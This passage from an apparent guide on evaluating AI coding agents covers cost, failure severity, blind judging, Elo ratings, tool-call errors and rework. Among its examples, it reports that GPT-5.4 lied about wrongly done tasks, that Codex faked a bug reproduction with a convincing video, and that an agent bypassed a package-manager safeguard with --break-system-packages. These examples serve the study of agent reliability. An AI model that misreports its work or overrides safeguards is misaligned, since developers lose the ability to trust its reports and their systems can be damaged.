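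Kryukov and Petrov also noticed that models fail in different ways. Fable 5 changed the files that needed fixing in only a quarter of its failed runs, whereas the GPT-5.6 models found the right files in nearly 80% of their failures but fixed them incorrectly. A change in the wrong file may be easier to spot in review than a subtle mistake in the right one, so models with similar success rates could carry quite different risks. However, each model failed only a few times, and Kryukov and Petrov call the pattern a hint.

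In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues also judged models by average success and cost, using tasks built from changes that engineers at the data company Databricks had already merged. They recommended GLM 5.2 for daily work because it was statistically tied with Opus 4.8 on quality and cost $1.28 a task, compared with $1.94 for Opus. Sonnet 5 is cheaper than Opus per token, but it used so many more tokens that it cost more per task, at $2.09, and it solved 81% of tasks to Opus's 87%.

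Bad work affects cost more directly if the total includes fixing it. In *Token Price Is the Wrong Number*, a developer who blogs as velimattiv (2026) measured the cost of getting one login feature past an AI reviewer that already decides which changes his organisation merges. The total ranged from about $7 to $70, depending on the model and harness. MAI-Code-1-Flash wrote its code for about five cents but needed so many rounds of correction that reviewing cost $8.27 in one run and $16.95 in another.

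This method counts only the faults that the reviewer catches. In a second experiment, velimattiv ran 38 hidden tests on the models' code after review. On the more complex feature, the reviewer had approved all three models' code in the first round, but Opus's passed 30 of the tests, GPT-5.5's 18 and Sonnet's 16. Some of the tests checked a security requirement and a safeguard against double billing. A fault in either could cost far more once live than the roughly $63 between the cheapest and most expensive results in the first experiment, but if the reviewer missed it, its cost would be counted as zero under this method.

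Of the published comparisons, Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) gives failure the most priority, at least in its advice. It recommends that teams decide how much failure they can tolerate before they test anything, then look for the cheapest model that meets the requirement. It adds that an overall quality score doesn't measure the risk of destructive actions, so teams need evidence about those actions specifically.

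Microsoft's comparison reports quality scores and costs for three software upgrades, with five runs for each setup. In an upgrade from Java 8 to Java 25, Sonnet 4.6 scored 97% and cost $12.71 a run, while GPT-6 Astra scored 93% and cost $67.33. These results are a good reason to use Sonnet for that upgrade if the two models are equally unlikely to do something destructive, but the comparison doesn't show whether they are.

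### Developers who want less variance

Some developers say they would trade peak performance for consistency. In gmays's December 2025 Hacker News thread *Codex vs. Claude Code (today)*, the user deepdarkforest wrote that Claude Code's best case was maybe a bit lower than Codex's, but that it had "less variance". According to this user, Codex could work for five hours but the result was usually worthless, while Claude Code was more consistent and therefore easier to trust and steer.

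Others in the discussion disagreed about the facts. One said nearly all the output from those five hours was excellent if the developer planned and tested properly. Another found that Codex made the fewest mistakes on difficult server code.

A few months later, some developers were saying the same thing about the competing product, Codex. Summarizer's *Switching to Codex* collects Hacker News comments on Anthropic's explanation of a decline in Claude Code's quality. One commenter had mostly switched to GPT-5.4 because, "although it's slightly less capable, it's massively more reliable". Another didn't believe Codex was better but was switching because it was more reliable.

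These two commenters come closer to showing the preference at issue than anyone who published a test, because each picked the agent they thought weaker. But "reliable" has more than one meaning here. The second commenter complained that Anthropic kept changing the product in ways that created extra work, which is about whether an agent behaves the same from month to month and has little to do with rare disasters. The discussion also attracted people already annoyed with Claude Code, so it can't show how common the preference is.

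Two other commenters use the agent they trust more where a failure would be more serious, but they disagree about which agent that is. In the December discussion, lmeyerov used Claude for code that would go live, because Codex kept departing from the plan, and Codex for prototypes, where quality mattered less. In a thread that rashidae started, a commenter preferred Codex for core logic "where failure is not acceptable", because it adds more safety checks, but found Claude better overall for their way of working.

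Some developers also stay with an agent after it has failed badly. In Every's *Vibe Check* (2026), the chief executive Dan Shipper calls GPT-5.4 his new "daily driver" for coding, although it had several times done a task wrongly and lied about it. Luu responded to another failure by using agents more, as described in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026). Codex had claimed to have found the change that caused a bug and produced a convincing video as proof, but the video came from an artificial setup that it had built to fake the bug.

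Both cases are more rational than they sound, because Luu discovered the fake by checking it by hand and Shipper knew what had gone wrong. Their losses were probably small compared with the time these agents saved them. Dishonesty is alarming, but under an expected-cost rule a lie is an ordinary failure if a developer catches it quickly and a severe one if nobody checks.

Unreliability can also lower a model's average, and developers can then reject the model on that basis without giving extra weight to its worst results. For example, *AgentLens* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse on Java tasks than its reputation suggested because it was unreliable when working in a loop, not because it wrote poor code.

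### How far practitioners put the worst case first

The published tests give little support to the claim that developers weigh rare severe failures above average quality. Of the six testers (Fullscript, Gradle, Kryukov and Petrov, Databricks, velimattiv and Microsoft), only Fullscript stated a rule that penalises a severe failure more than an ordinary one, and even its choice was settled by cost. None of the six rejected a model with a better average because of its worst run. The forum comments support a weaker claim, that some developers will accept a less capable agent if it behaves more predictably.

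But the tests are also weak evidence that developers don't care about severe failures, because most of the tests could hardly have produced one. Fullscript gave each attempt a separate copy of the code, and Gradle used an isolated container. An agent can't delete a customer database from either. A hidden fault might do no damage until weeks later, after the developer has published the results. So a developer who feared disasters most could run the same tests, see none and choose on cost.

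In Notion, Amplify and Vercel's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, respondents picked up to three main considerations when choosing a model for production. Accuracy or quality came first with 67%, followed by cost and the ability to work as an agent, both with 53%. Only 20% picked reliability, but that option also covered uptime, so some of them may have been thinking of service outages. Respondents worried about damaging errors may have picked quality instead. The survey covers AI products in general as well as coding.

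*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers specifically about coding agents and found that 73% match the model to the difficulty of the task and 59% to particular capabilities. Only 9% said that cost and usage limits had no effect on how they used agents. Difficulty is a poor guide to risk, since changing one value in a live payment system may be easy but risky, and a developer who sorts tasks by difficulty would give it to the cheapest model.

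The published comparisons are a self-selected sample, written by people who had the time to run a test and a reason to write it up. Databricks and Microsoft, for example, sell AI services, and an article about spending less on AI is useful to their customers. A team that has just lost its data is more likely to write about the accident than to publish a comparison of models. A count of the published verdicts therefore reflects the priorities of people who publish benchmarks, which may differ from those of developers in general.

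Most companies probably choose without publishing anything. Orosz (2026), in *Deepdive*, asked ten technology companies how they pick their tools. At the smallest companies, engineers tried a tool for about two weeks and kept it if they liked it. At companies with 150 or more engineers, existing contracts, price and security reviews often mattered more. A security review can reject a tool no matter how good the code it writes is, so some companies may rule out one kind of worst case before they compare models.

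## Blind judging of code and what a vote leaves out

Gradle's reviewer knew which model had written each fix. In a blind comparison, the judge doesn't know, so a model's reputation is less likely to sway the verdict. But if the judge only picks a winner, even a blind comparison leaves no record of how badly the loser failed.

### Why hide the names

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people a language model to use and a page describing it. For a third of them, the page described a better model than the one they had, and for another third, a worse one. Before starting, those who read about a better model rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who read about a worse one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, which included writing a job-related message and inventing acronyms, the gap had narrowed but not closed, although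 the description had made no difference to the quality of the work. In coding, failed tests might correct a false impression faster.

Code reviewers respond to labels too. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code under different labels. The engineers rated code as slightly better, more readable and more secure when its label named a principal engineer rather than a junior one as the author. A label saying the author had used AI made no detectable difference.

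Neither experiment varied the price or brand of a coding model, but price and brand could plausibly have the same effect. A developer who pays a lot for one model has a reason to want it to win. AI judges need blinding too. In one comparison in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's output scored 60% when labeled Claude and 18.48% when labeled Gemini.

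Knowing a model's name can also be useful, since a judge can then consider evidence from past use, such as the model deleting a colleague's files last month. This evidence is better added after the blind scoring, because a judge who has it in mind while reading can't tell how much of the verdict comes from the code.

### How to run a blind comparison

1. Start every model from the same commit, as in any head-to-head comparison, and give the copies of the project numbers, not model names.
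2. Have a colleague or a script match numbers to models at random and keep the key.
3. Remove author names, commit messages, descriptions and timestamps, leaving only the changed code.
4. Shuffle the order for each task, so that the judge doesn't always read the same model first.
5. Run the same checks on every output, then write down the scores and reasons before anyone opens the key.
6. Use at least two judges who don't confer.

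*EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes similar rules for companies that test AI systems, with a third judge to settle disagreements. It also sets a minimum for agreement between judges, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The minimum score for agreement between judges, corrected for chance, is 0.6. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, they have to agree on 80% of comparisons to reach it. When they fall short, *EnterpriseVal* recommends rewriting the scoring guide.

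In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabelled work by AI models and human experts in 44 occupations. The judges agreed with one another 71% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.42 if chance agreement is 50%. A single judge's slight preference may therefore reflect the judge's own taste as much as the quality of the code.

### Clues that give a model away

Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, trained a program to identify which of five coding agents had written a pull request, which is a proposed change together with its description. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.2, the program scored 0.89 using the descriptions and commit messages, and 0.59 using the code alone.

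The agents' writing habits were distinctive. Copilot opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code's typical commit message was 231 characters long, and Codex's was 35. In a test on the full, uneven mix of agents, removing names, links and signature lines lowered the program's score only from 0.973 to 0.947. Removing the agents' names is therefore not enough, and the person preparing the test should delete the messages altogether.

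The code itself still gives some clues to which agent wrote it, such as Claude Code's denser comments. But the agents in Ghaleb's data worked on different projects, so the program may have told them apart partly by project differences. The pull requests also date from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

The text a model writes for the user can also identify the model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames, but noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

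Judges may also know things that aren't in the output. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, hid authors' names in 5,217 code reviews at Google. According to *Does removing author identity in code reviews reduce bias?*, reviewers still knew who the author was in 77% of cases, excluding a special type of review for language style, presumably because colleagues know who is working on what. In a test of models, a judge who watched the runs may remember which one took half an hour.

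### The colleague who could not tell

In a May 2026 forum post, a developer described an informal blind test with a colleague who was convinced that Claude was better. The developer used GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code to make some changes the colleague needed, giving both models the same prompts and rejecting none of their suggestions. The colleague couldn't tell from the code alone which model had written which change. The developer attributed the colleague's preference to marketing.

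Several people replied that the code was the wrong thing to compare. One pointed out that a tool that finishes in ten minutes with little guidance is better than one that needs an hour, four times the money and a lot of steering, even if both produce the same code. That is a good reason to measure time, cost and steering, but it doesn't show that Claude was ahead on any of them. The developer gave no steering in this test, so the tools can't have differed on that.

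A second problem with the test is that readers who can't tell which model wrote each change may still think one change is better. Recognising a model requires familiarity with its habits, but judging quality requires understanding the task. Suppose one change handles all payments correctly and the other drops those made on 29 February. A careful reader could find the missing payments without knowing which model wrote the code. Another reader might recognise Claude by its comments even though the two changes are equally good.

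To test whether Claude was better, the developer should have asked which change the colleague would rather merge. If the colleague had chosen Claude's about half the time over many tasks, that would have seriously weakened their claim. The test the developer ran casts doubt on whether Claude's code is recognisably better at a glance, but the developer didn't say how many changes it involved.

### Four models, one feature

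In *Model Showdown Round 5*, Rob describes a more careful test. Four models each added an image manager to the administration pages of his blog. It had to list the image folders, flag "orphaned" ones that belonged to no post, and let him delete them.

Rob fixed three problems first. The shared environment had an outdated version of Node, which runs the blog's software, and the standing instructions for agents listed the wrong version to install. The draft prompt also named each branch after its model, so the agents could have worked out that they were in a contest. Rob renamed the branches run-1 to run-4, then scored the results on seven weighted criteria before revealing the model names.

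| Model | Folders flagged as orphaned | Correctness (out of 5) | Weighted total | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 8 | 5.0 | 4.70 | 9.2 min | $18.09 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 5.0 | 4.63 | 15.2 min | $1.64 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.60 | 28.1 min | $15.83 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 8 | 4.0 | 3.15 | 6.4 min | $0 (own computer) |

(The totals follow from Rob's scores and weights. Rob's published totals are 4.68, 4.48, 4.36 and 3.18, which give the same order.)

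The top three are almost level on quality but far apart on time and cost, which supports the forum replies about process.

The orphan column matters more, because a user who trusted a wrong list could have deleted images from published posts. Only one folder was really orphaned, but three of the models flagged eight, next to a button for deleting them. Opus 4.6, which came third, made the same mistake at first, but it noticed that one of the flagged folders belonged to a post and corrected its method until only the real orphan remained.

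Rob praised Opus 4.6 for this and gave it full marks for engineering judgement, but also gave two of the models with wrong lists full marks for correctness. Taking half a point off correctness for each wrong list would have put Opus 4.6 first. That penalty may be about right, because the images were in git and Rob could probably have restored them. It would have been far too small if the folders had held the only copies of customers' documents.

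The blinding wasn't perfect either. Rob's notes from the blind stage record that run 3 "took the longest", so Rob already knew something about the running times. Rob also mentions a "judging thread" on Opus 4.7, the model that came first, so it is unclear how much of the judging a person did. Rob reports mixing up Sonnet and Opus 4.6 when guessing which model wrote which code, but the guesses in the published notes are correct for both. The test is more useful as an example of how to set up a blind comparison than as evidence of how well people can identify models.

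### Blind voting inside an editor

In January 2026, Cognition added blind comparisons of models to its code editor, Windsurf (now Devin Desktop). Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) argues that developers rely on faulty memories and "vibes" to choose models, and that votes cast during their own work are better evidence.

Windsurf's documentation page *Arena Mode* describes how two agents work on a developer's request in separate worktrees. If the developer has let Windsurf choose the models at random from a group, their names stay hidden. The developer can continue either conversation before clicking "X is better". Windsurf then reveals the names and discards the losing conversation. The votes count toward a personal ranking and a global one.

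This covers several steps in the protocol, and the tasks are real. But the developer can see which agent finishes first. Websites that run similar contests usually hold back the faster answer until both are ready. Cognition doesn't, because it wants votes to reflect speed as well as quality.

Speed made a large difference to the votes. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports 40,000 votes in the first week, with Gemini 3 Flash ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 ahead of GPT-5.2. Cognition's product manager concluded that "the people want speed". Cognition's own fast model, SWE-1.5, also beat Haiku. The company acknowledges that this result may look self-serving and has published its confidence intervals.

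Developers can vote for the first answer before the second arrives. Preferring a fast answer that is good enough makes sense for everyday requests, but a quick vote is a poor way to find faults that only show up on careful reading.

In *Windsurf's Arena Mode Lets You Blind-Test AI Models. I Tried It*, West reports doing 50 blind match-ups and correctly telling Claude from GPT about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. West's list of models doesn't match the one in Windsurf's documentation, so the account deserves some caution.

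### Why a 90% win rate can hide a disaster

Arenas usually turn votes into ratings on a scale like Elo, which comes from chess. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for the expected score of model A against model B, where R is a model's rating:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 points about 76%, as *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) works out. Turning the formula round gives the lead that matches a win rate p:

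lead = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

Suppose model A wins nine comparisons narrowly and loses the tenth disastrously. Its win rate is 90%, so its rating lead is 400 × log10(9), or about 382 points.

After each comparison, the basic Elo system updates a model's rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K controls how far ratings move, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives it as 4 for Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. If model A leads by 382 points, it gains 0.4 points for a win and drops 3.6 for a loss, so nine wins and one loss leave its rating unchanged.

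This calculation doesn't account for severity. A loses 3.6 points whether the judge dislikes a variable name or the code deletes the customer database. If each win saves six minutes and the loss wastes 40 hours, the developer ends up about 39 hours worse off with A than with B, even though A leads by 382 points. More votes would make the win rate more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect severity.

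Ratings also miss cases where both models fail. Chatbot Arena lets voters choose "both are bad", but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) excludes those votes when calculating ratings and counts a tie as half a win for each model. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of the 1.26 million older votes studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026).

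Votes show developers which output people usually prefer, and for routine work that may be enough. They help less when models are close. In a set of coding votes where people could run the programs, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that 41% of model pairs were near-ties. The models in some of those pairs may differ in how severely they fail, but the votes don't record severity.

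### What to record besides the winner

A plain win rate counts every loss the same. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in comparisons it had lost to a human expert. These professionals rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about another 26% bad and unfit for use. In 23% of the ratings, they preferred GPT-5's work, contrary to the original verdict. Most of the rest, nearly half of the total, was acceptable but weaker than the expert's.

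Even a severity grade can hide differences that matter to the person paying. *Priced, not passed* (2026) tested AI agents on accounting audits. One agent missed problems at random, another raised too many false alarms, and a third overlooked the same kinds of problem every time. Agents that fail in these different ways can have the same average accuracy, and the differences showed only when the study put a price on each failure.

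For each output, including the winner, a judge of code should therefore write down:

- whether it is usable as delivered, and how many minutes of rework it needs
- the worst fault, what it would cost if nobody noticed, and whether the damage could be undone
- how the judge checked it, such as by reading it, running the tests or trying the program

The judge should also note how close the decision was. In Windsurf, it makes sense to do all this before clicking "X is better", since the click discards the other conversation. After opening the key, the developer can add how long each run took, what it cost, how much steering it needed and any errors the agent made.

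The severity grades need written definitions, such as "deletes data that a backup can't restore", because a label like "very bad" may not mean the same thing next year. When Chen and colleagues followed 14 pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The same voters became harsher, though they didn't change their minds about which model was stronger. A developer can check for this by mixing a few old outputs into each new round. If those outputs get worse grades than before, the standard has probably shifted.

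Some faults appear only after the vote. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected votes on websites built by two models whose names were hidden, and kept only the votes of people who had spent between one and ten minutes trying the sites. That is long enough to find a broken button, but not a fault in a monthly billing run. Developers who keep the scores and a record of which model wrote which code can correct the scores when such a fault appears.

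## Counting tool-calling errors and rework

The harness logs every tool call, so a developer can count the calls that failed. The developer can also measure how much rework is needed after the agent reports that it is done. These measures supply some of the information that a blind vote leaves out, and both can distinguish between models that solve the same number of tasks. They are much worse at revealing severe failures, because the most damaging calls usually succeed and a hidden fault leads to no rework until somebody finds it.

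### Types of error in the log

A tool call can go wrong in several ways:

- A malformed call doesn't fit the format that the tool expects. It may lack a required field or include one that doesn't exist.
- A call to the wrong tool names one that the harness doesn't offer, or one outside the agent's role.
- A call with a bad path points to a file or folder that doesn't exist.
- A mismatched edit asks the harness to replace text that isn't in the file.
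- In a repeated loop, the agent keeps sending the same failing call without changing anything.

Some errors aren't the model's fault. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz, two engineers at the code editor Cursor, explain how they sort their agent's errors by cause. They separate invalid arguments from outages at outside services, timeouts and calls that the user cancelled, and they treat any error they can't explain as a bug in the harness. Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records for *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. Developers comparing models should therefore leave outages out of their error counts and check timeouts one by one, since a slow search may be due to an overloaded tool or a badly written query.

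Strong models make few of the crudest errors. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) logged failures such as unreadable replies, empty replies, misdirected messages and calls to the wrong tool. Qwen3-32B had one of these in 54 of 250 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 7 of 220, and Claude Opus 4.7 in none of 250. Yet Opus 4.7's changes passed the tests on only 27 of 50 tasks taken from an older benchmark. The absence of these errors shows that a model can use its tools, but is little evidence that its work is correct.

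Some errors also don't show up as failures in the log. Agents in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, often searched for files with the pattern `*.py`, which many search tools apply to every folder. Kiro's tool needed `**/*.py` to search every folder, so it found nothing but recorded a successful call. According to Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)*, 26% of searches had a wrong pattern, and each failed search added about five turns. Adding a line to the tool's description reduced the share to 0.3%.

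The harness may even make it unclear which model did the work. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Coding Benchmark (May 2026)* describes a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenCode harness, where an incompatibility made the model's calls fail from the second turn. OpenCode recorded the error deep in its logs, where it was easy to miss, and switched to Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote most of the files. Anyone counting errors in the finished project would have attributed Opus's mistakes to DeepSeek.

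The most serious gap in error counts is that they miss well-formed calls that do damage. If an agent sends a valid command to delete a customer table and the database executes it, the log records a success. That call scores the same as a correct edit, and better than a harmless attempt to open a file that doesn't exist.

### A failed edit and its repair

Many agents edit files by search and replace. The following invented example shows how such an edit can fail and how the agent repairs it:

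1. The agent adds the line `total=price*qty` to a file. A formatter, which is a program that tidies the layout of code, changes it to `total = price * qty`.
2. The agent now wants to add tax. It sends a tool call with the file's path, the old text `total=price*qty` and the new text `total=price*qty*(1+tax)`.
3. The harness looks for the exact old text, finds no match and returns an error. The file stays as it was.
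4. The model sees the error, reads the file again and notices the spaces.
5. It sends the edit again with the correct old text. The harness finds one match, replaces it and reports success.

Kiro's team found that formatters cause repeated failures of this kind. The log here contains one error, which added two calls (the failed edit and the second reading). The finished code does the same thing as it would have without the error.

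Now suppose the line appears twice, once for ordinary customers and once for charities that pay no tax. Some edit tools have an option to replace every match. If the agent switches it on, the harness changes both lines without logging an error, and the company starts charging charities tax. In the first case, the error stopped a mistaken edit from changing the file.

### Why recovery matters more than the count

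Long runs usually contain errors. If each of a run's 160 tool calls has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 80%. The 1% rate is realistic, since Heule and Katz report getting every tool in Cursor to at least 99% reliability. A run of 160 calls is long but not unusual. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, one model's median was 166 steps, and the number of steps was only weakly related to the score.

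If e is the chance that a call fails, r the share of errors that the agent repairs and n the number of calls, then:

share of runs with no errors = (1 − e)^n

share of runs with no error outstanding at the end = (1 − e × (1 − r))^n

If an agent makes 160 calls per run with a 1% error rate, only 20% of runs are free of errors. But if it repairs 95% of its errors, 92% of runs end with no unrepaired errors. The table compares this agent with one that makes half as many errors but repairs fewer of them.

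| | Error rate per call | Share repaired | Runs with no errors | Runs with none outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1% | 95% | 20% | 92% |
| Model D | 0.5% | 70% | 45% | 79% |

A developer who only counts errors will prefer model D, although it leaves an unrepaired error in 21% of its runs and model C in 8%. (The formulas assume that errors are independent. In practice they cluster, which makes more runs error-free and the bad runs worse.)

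Snorkel AI, which sells training data and test environments, analysed about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs by eight models on 99 tasks in *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026). Failed runs had 2.71 errors on average, not many more than the 2.09 in successful runs, but agents recovered from 73.5% of the errors in failed runs and 95.0% in successful ones. That leaves about 0.7 unrepaired errors per failed run and 0.1 per successful run.

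The contrast is partly circular, because a run is unlikely to succeed unless the agent gets past every error that blocks the task. A language model also labelled the errors, and it may have been more likely to label one "recovered" if the run ended well. Comparing whole models avoids some of this circularity. Qwen 3 Coder and Nemotron 3 Nano made errors at nearly the same rate, 3.04 and 2.97 per task, but Qwen recovered from 83.5% of its errors and Nemotron from 70.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest errors, 2.09 per task, and recovered from the highest share of them, 87.0%.

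Recovery also depends on the type of error. Mistakes in typing or running commands made up 37% of the total, and agents recovered from 85% of them. They recovered from only 35% of network errors, since a model usually can't repair a connection. If the network failed during one model's runs, that model's recovery rate would look poor for reasons unrelated to its ability.

Repaired errors are worth reviewing too, because the repair itself can cause harm. In one of Snorkel's examples of successful recovery, Python's package installer blocked changes to packages that the operating system manages, and the agent bypassed the block with the option `--break-system-packages`. That's a reasonable fix in a disposable sandbox. On a developer's own computer, it still counts as a recovery even though it overrides a safeguard and may damage other programs.

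Heule and Katz also point out that errors from failed tool calls stay in the prompt, where they use up tokens and can make the model's later decisions worse. Sometimes an agent goes completely off course after one failed call. They therefore treat the error rate as a warning sign and judge the quality of the agent's work by other measures.

### Newer Claude models and pi's edit tool

Error counts depend on how well a model suits the harness. In *Better Models* (July 2026), Armin Ronacher reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 handled one edit tool worse than older Claude models did. The tool belongs to pi, the minimal harness that Fullscript tested. One call to the tool can include several replacements, each with an old text and a new text. The newer models sometimes added a made-up field, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`. In the failed calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and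 new texts were correct, but pi rejected the calls because of the extra field and prompted the model to retry.

The fault appeared only in some longer sessions, after the model had read files and diagnosed a problem. A fresh request to edit a file didn't trigger it. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate. Turning on strict mode, which makes the model's calls follow the tool's definition, stopped the failures in his tests.

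Ronacher attributes this to Anthropic now training its models in Claude Code or something very like it. Claude Code's ordinary edit tool has a simpler format, with one old text, one new text and an optional setting to replace every match. It also accepts alternative names for fields and ignores fields it doesn't recognise. A slightly malformed call would therefore still complete the task and earn a reward during training, so training would do little to discourage such calls. Ronacher guesses that Opus has learned to expect one optional extra field in an edit, and makes up a field name when a tool has no such field.

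He calls this his strongest hypothesis, but outsiders can't easily test it because Anthropic doesn't publish its training setup or Claude Code's source code. The Codex models he tried showed no such decline, which fits the idea that Anthropic's training is the cause.

According to Heule and Katz, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which describe a change line by line, while Anthropic trains its models to use search and replace. Either company's models can use both formats, but they make more mistakes and use more reasoning tokens with the unfamiliar one, so Cursor gives each model the format it knows. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Better Models*, asks whether harnesses like pi should offer several edit tools for the same reason.

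A developer who tests Opus 4.8 against an older Claude model in pi may well count more errors for Opus 4.8, even if its edits are better. Those errors waste time and tokens for anyone who uses pi without strict mode. In Claude Code, the same calls would go through without a visible error, so the count from pi is no reason to avoid the model there.

### Equal scores, different runs

The log also shows how much work an agent did. In *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles*, Plantenberg and Damonte ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Junie, a coding agent made by the programming-tools company JetBrains. The two models solved the same number of tasks on one of JetBrains' private benchmarks. Opus took an average of 184 steps and cost $2.79 a run. Gemini took 271 steps but cost only $1.24, so the number of steps is a poor guide to cost.

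*SWEeper-Bench* (2026), in which agents find bugs by using a program, shows a larger gap. Grok 4.6 passed 59.0% of the tasks, taking 12 minutes and costing $6.41 per task. Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5%, taking 102 minutes and costing $0.76 per task. The two models ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference.

Extra steps can be useful if the agent checks its work with them, but they can also lead it to change things nobody asked about. On one task that both models solved, Opus finished in 53 steps and edited only the file that needed changing. Gemini took 192 steps and edited four other files as well. Both changes passed the tests, but a reviewer would have had to read and probably undo Gemini's extra edits.

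On 523 tasks from four benchmarks, Opus solved 267 and Gemini 254. Plantenberg and Damonte used language models to judge the quality of the changes. The judges found significant redundancy in 15.3% of Gemini's runs and 6.5% of Opus's. They also flagged Gemini more often for relying on functions, files or settings without checking that they existed. However, Opus ended 123 runs without executing any check, while Gemini was more likely to run one and use the result.

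The judges relied heavily on a single reference solution for each task, so they may have marked down valid changes that solved it differently. The profiles also come from one harness. Still, the profiles show why two models with nearly the same score may leave different kinds of work for the developer.

### Ways to measure rework

Developers can measure rework in minutes, prompts, lines or discarded changes:

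| Measure | What to count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until usable | Time spent reading, testing and repairing the change | Depends on who does the work |
| Correction prompts | Follow-up requests that put a mistake right | Some take seconds and others an hour |
| Lines rewritten | Share of the agent's code that people later change | A one-line repair can take all day to find |
| Changes abandoned | Share of runs whose work nobody keeps | Ignores repairs to the changes they keep |

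Minutes are the best unit for comparing the rework that models cause, because the developer can add them directly to the time lost to severe failures. Measuring them requires somebody to finish the job. If the same person repairs two models' attempts at one task, the second repair will probably go faster because they already know the problem, so the developer should alternate which model's attempt comes first.

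Prompts are easier to count. *UserSWE* (2026) uses a similar measure, giving agents credit for passing all the tests in as few turns of conversation as possible. In real work, however, a follow-up isn't always a correction. Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions from professional software engineers for *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in those, people switched between asking questions, planning, reviewing and other kinds of request. A developer who counted every message would penalise an agent that people kept using because it was helpful. Cursor tries to avoid this by having a language model read the replies for signs that the user is satisfied, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfied, such as pasting in an error report.

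Cursor also tracks what share of an agent's code is still in the project after fixed periods. The measure takes no effort from the user and covers real work. But people may delete good code because their plans changed, and they keep faulty code until they notice the fault. An error in a tax calculation could survive for months and count in the agent's favour.

The option to abandon a change roughly limits how much rework it can cause. If repairing the change would take longer than starting again, a sensible developer discards it and loses the time already spent on it. This limit applies only when the developer realises how bad the change is.

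A failed test is also a poor guide to how much work remains. Plantenberg and Damonte examined 216 tasks that both Opus and Gemini failed, and their judges thought each model had at least partly found the cause in more than 85% of them. In one case, both agents corrected a faulty setting in one place but missed the same fault in companion code. A developer could finish that repair quickly. Work can also remain after tests pass. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that when agents reorganise code, most keep the tests passing but often miss places that need the same change or leave unused code behind.

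### Changes that pass the tests but need more work

The most direct evidence on this comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It reported in March 2026 that maintainers of three open-source projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests (METR, 2026).

Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for more work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the share of changes that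 maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, compared with 35 points before it.

The human fixes show that a change may be rejected over something minor, so METR also asked how close each change was to being mergeable. When it counted every change more than 80% of the way to being mergeable as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test results, so minor complaints don't explain most of the gap.

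Maintainers gave poor code quality, damage to other code, or a failure to fix the problem at all as the main reason for each rejection. These reasons show changes in severity that the pass rate does not capture. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly moved, but the main problem in many failures shifted from not passing the tests to poor code quality. In the earlier step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7, maintainers accepted far more changes but also found more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem.

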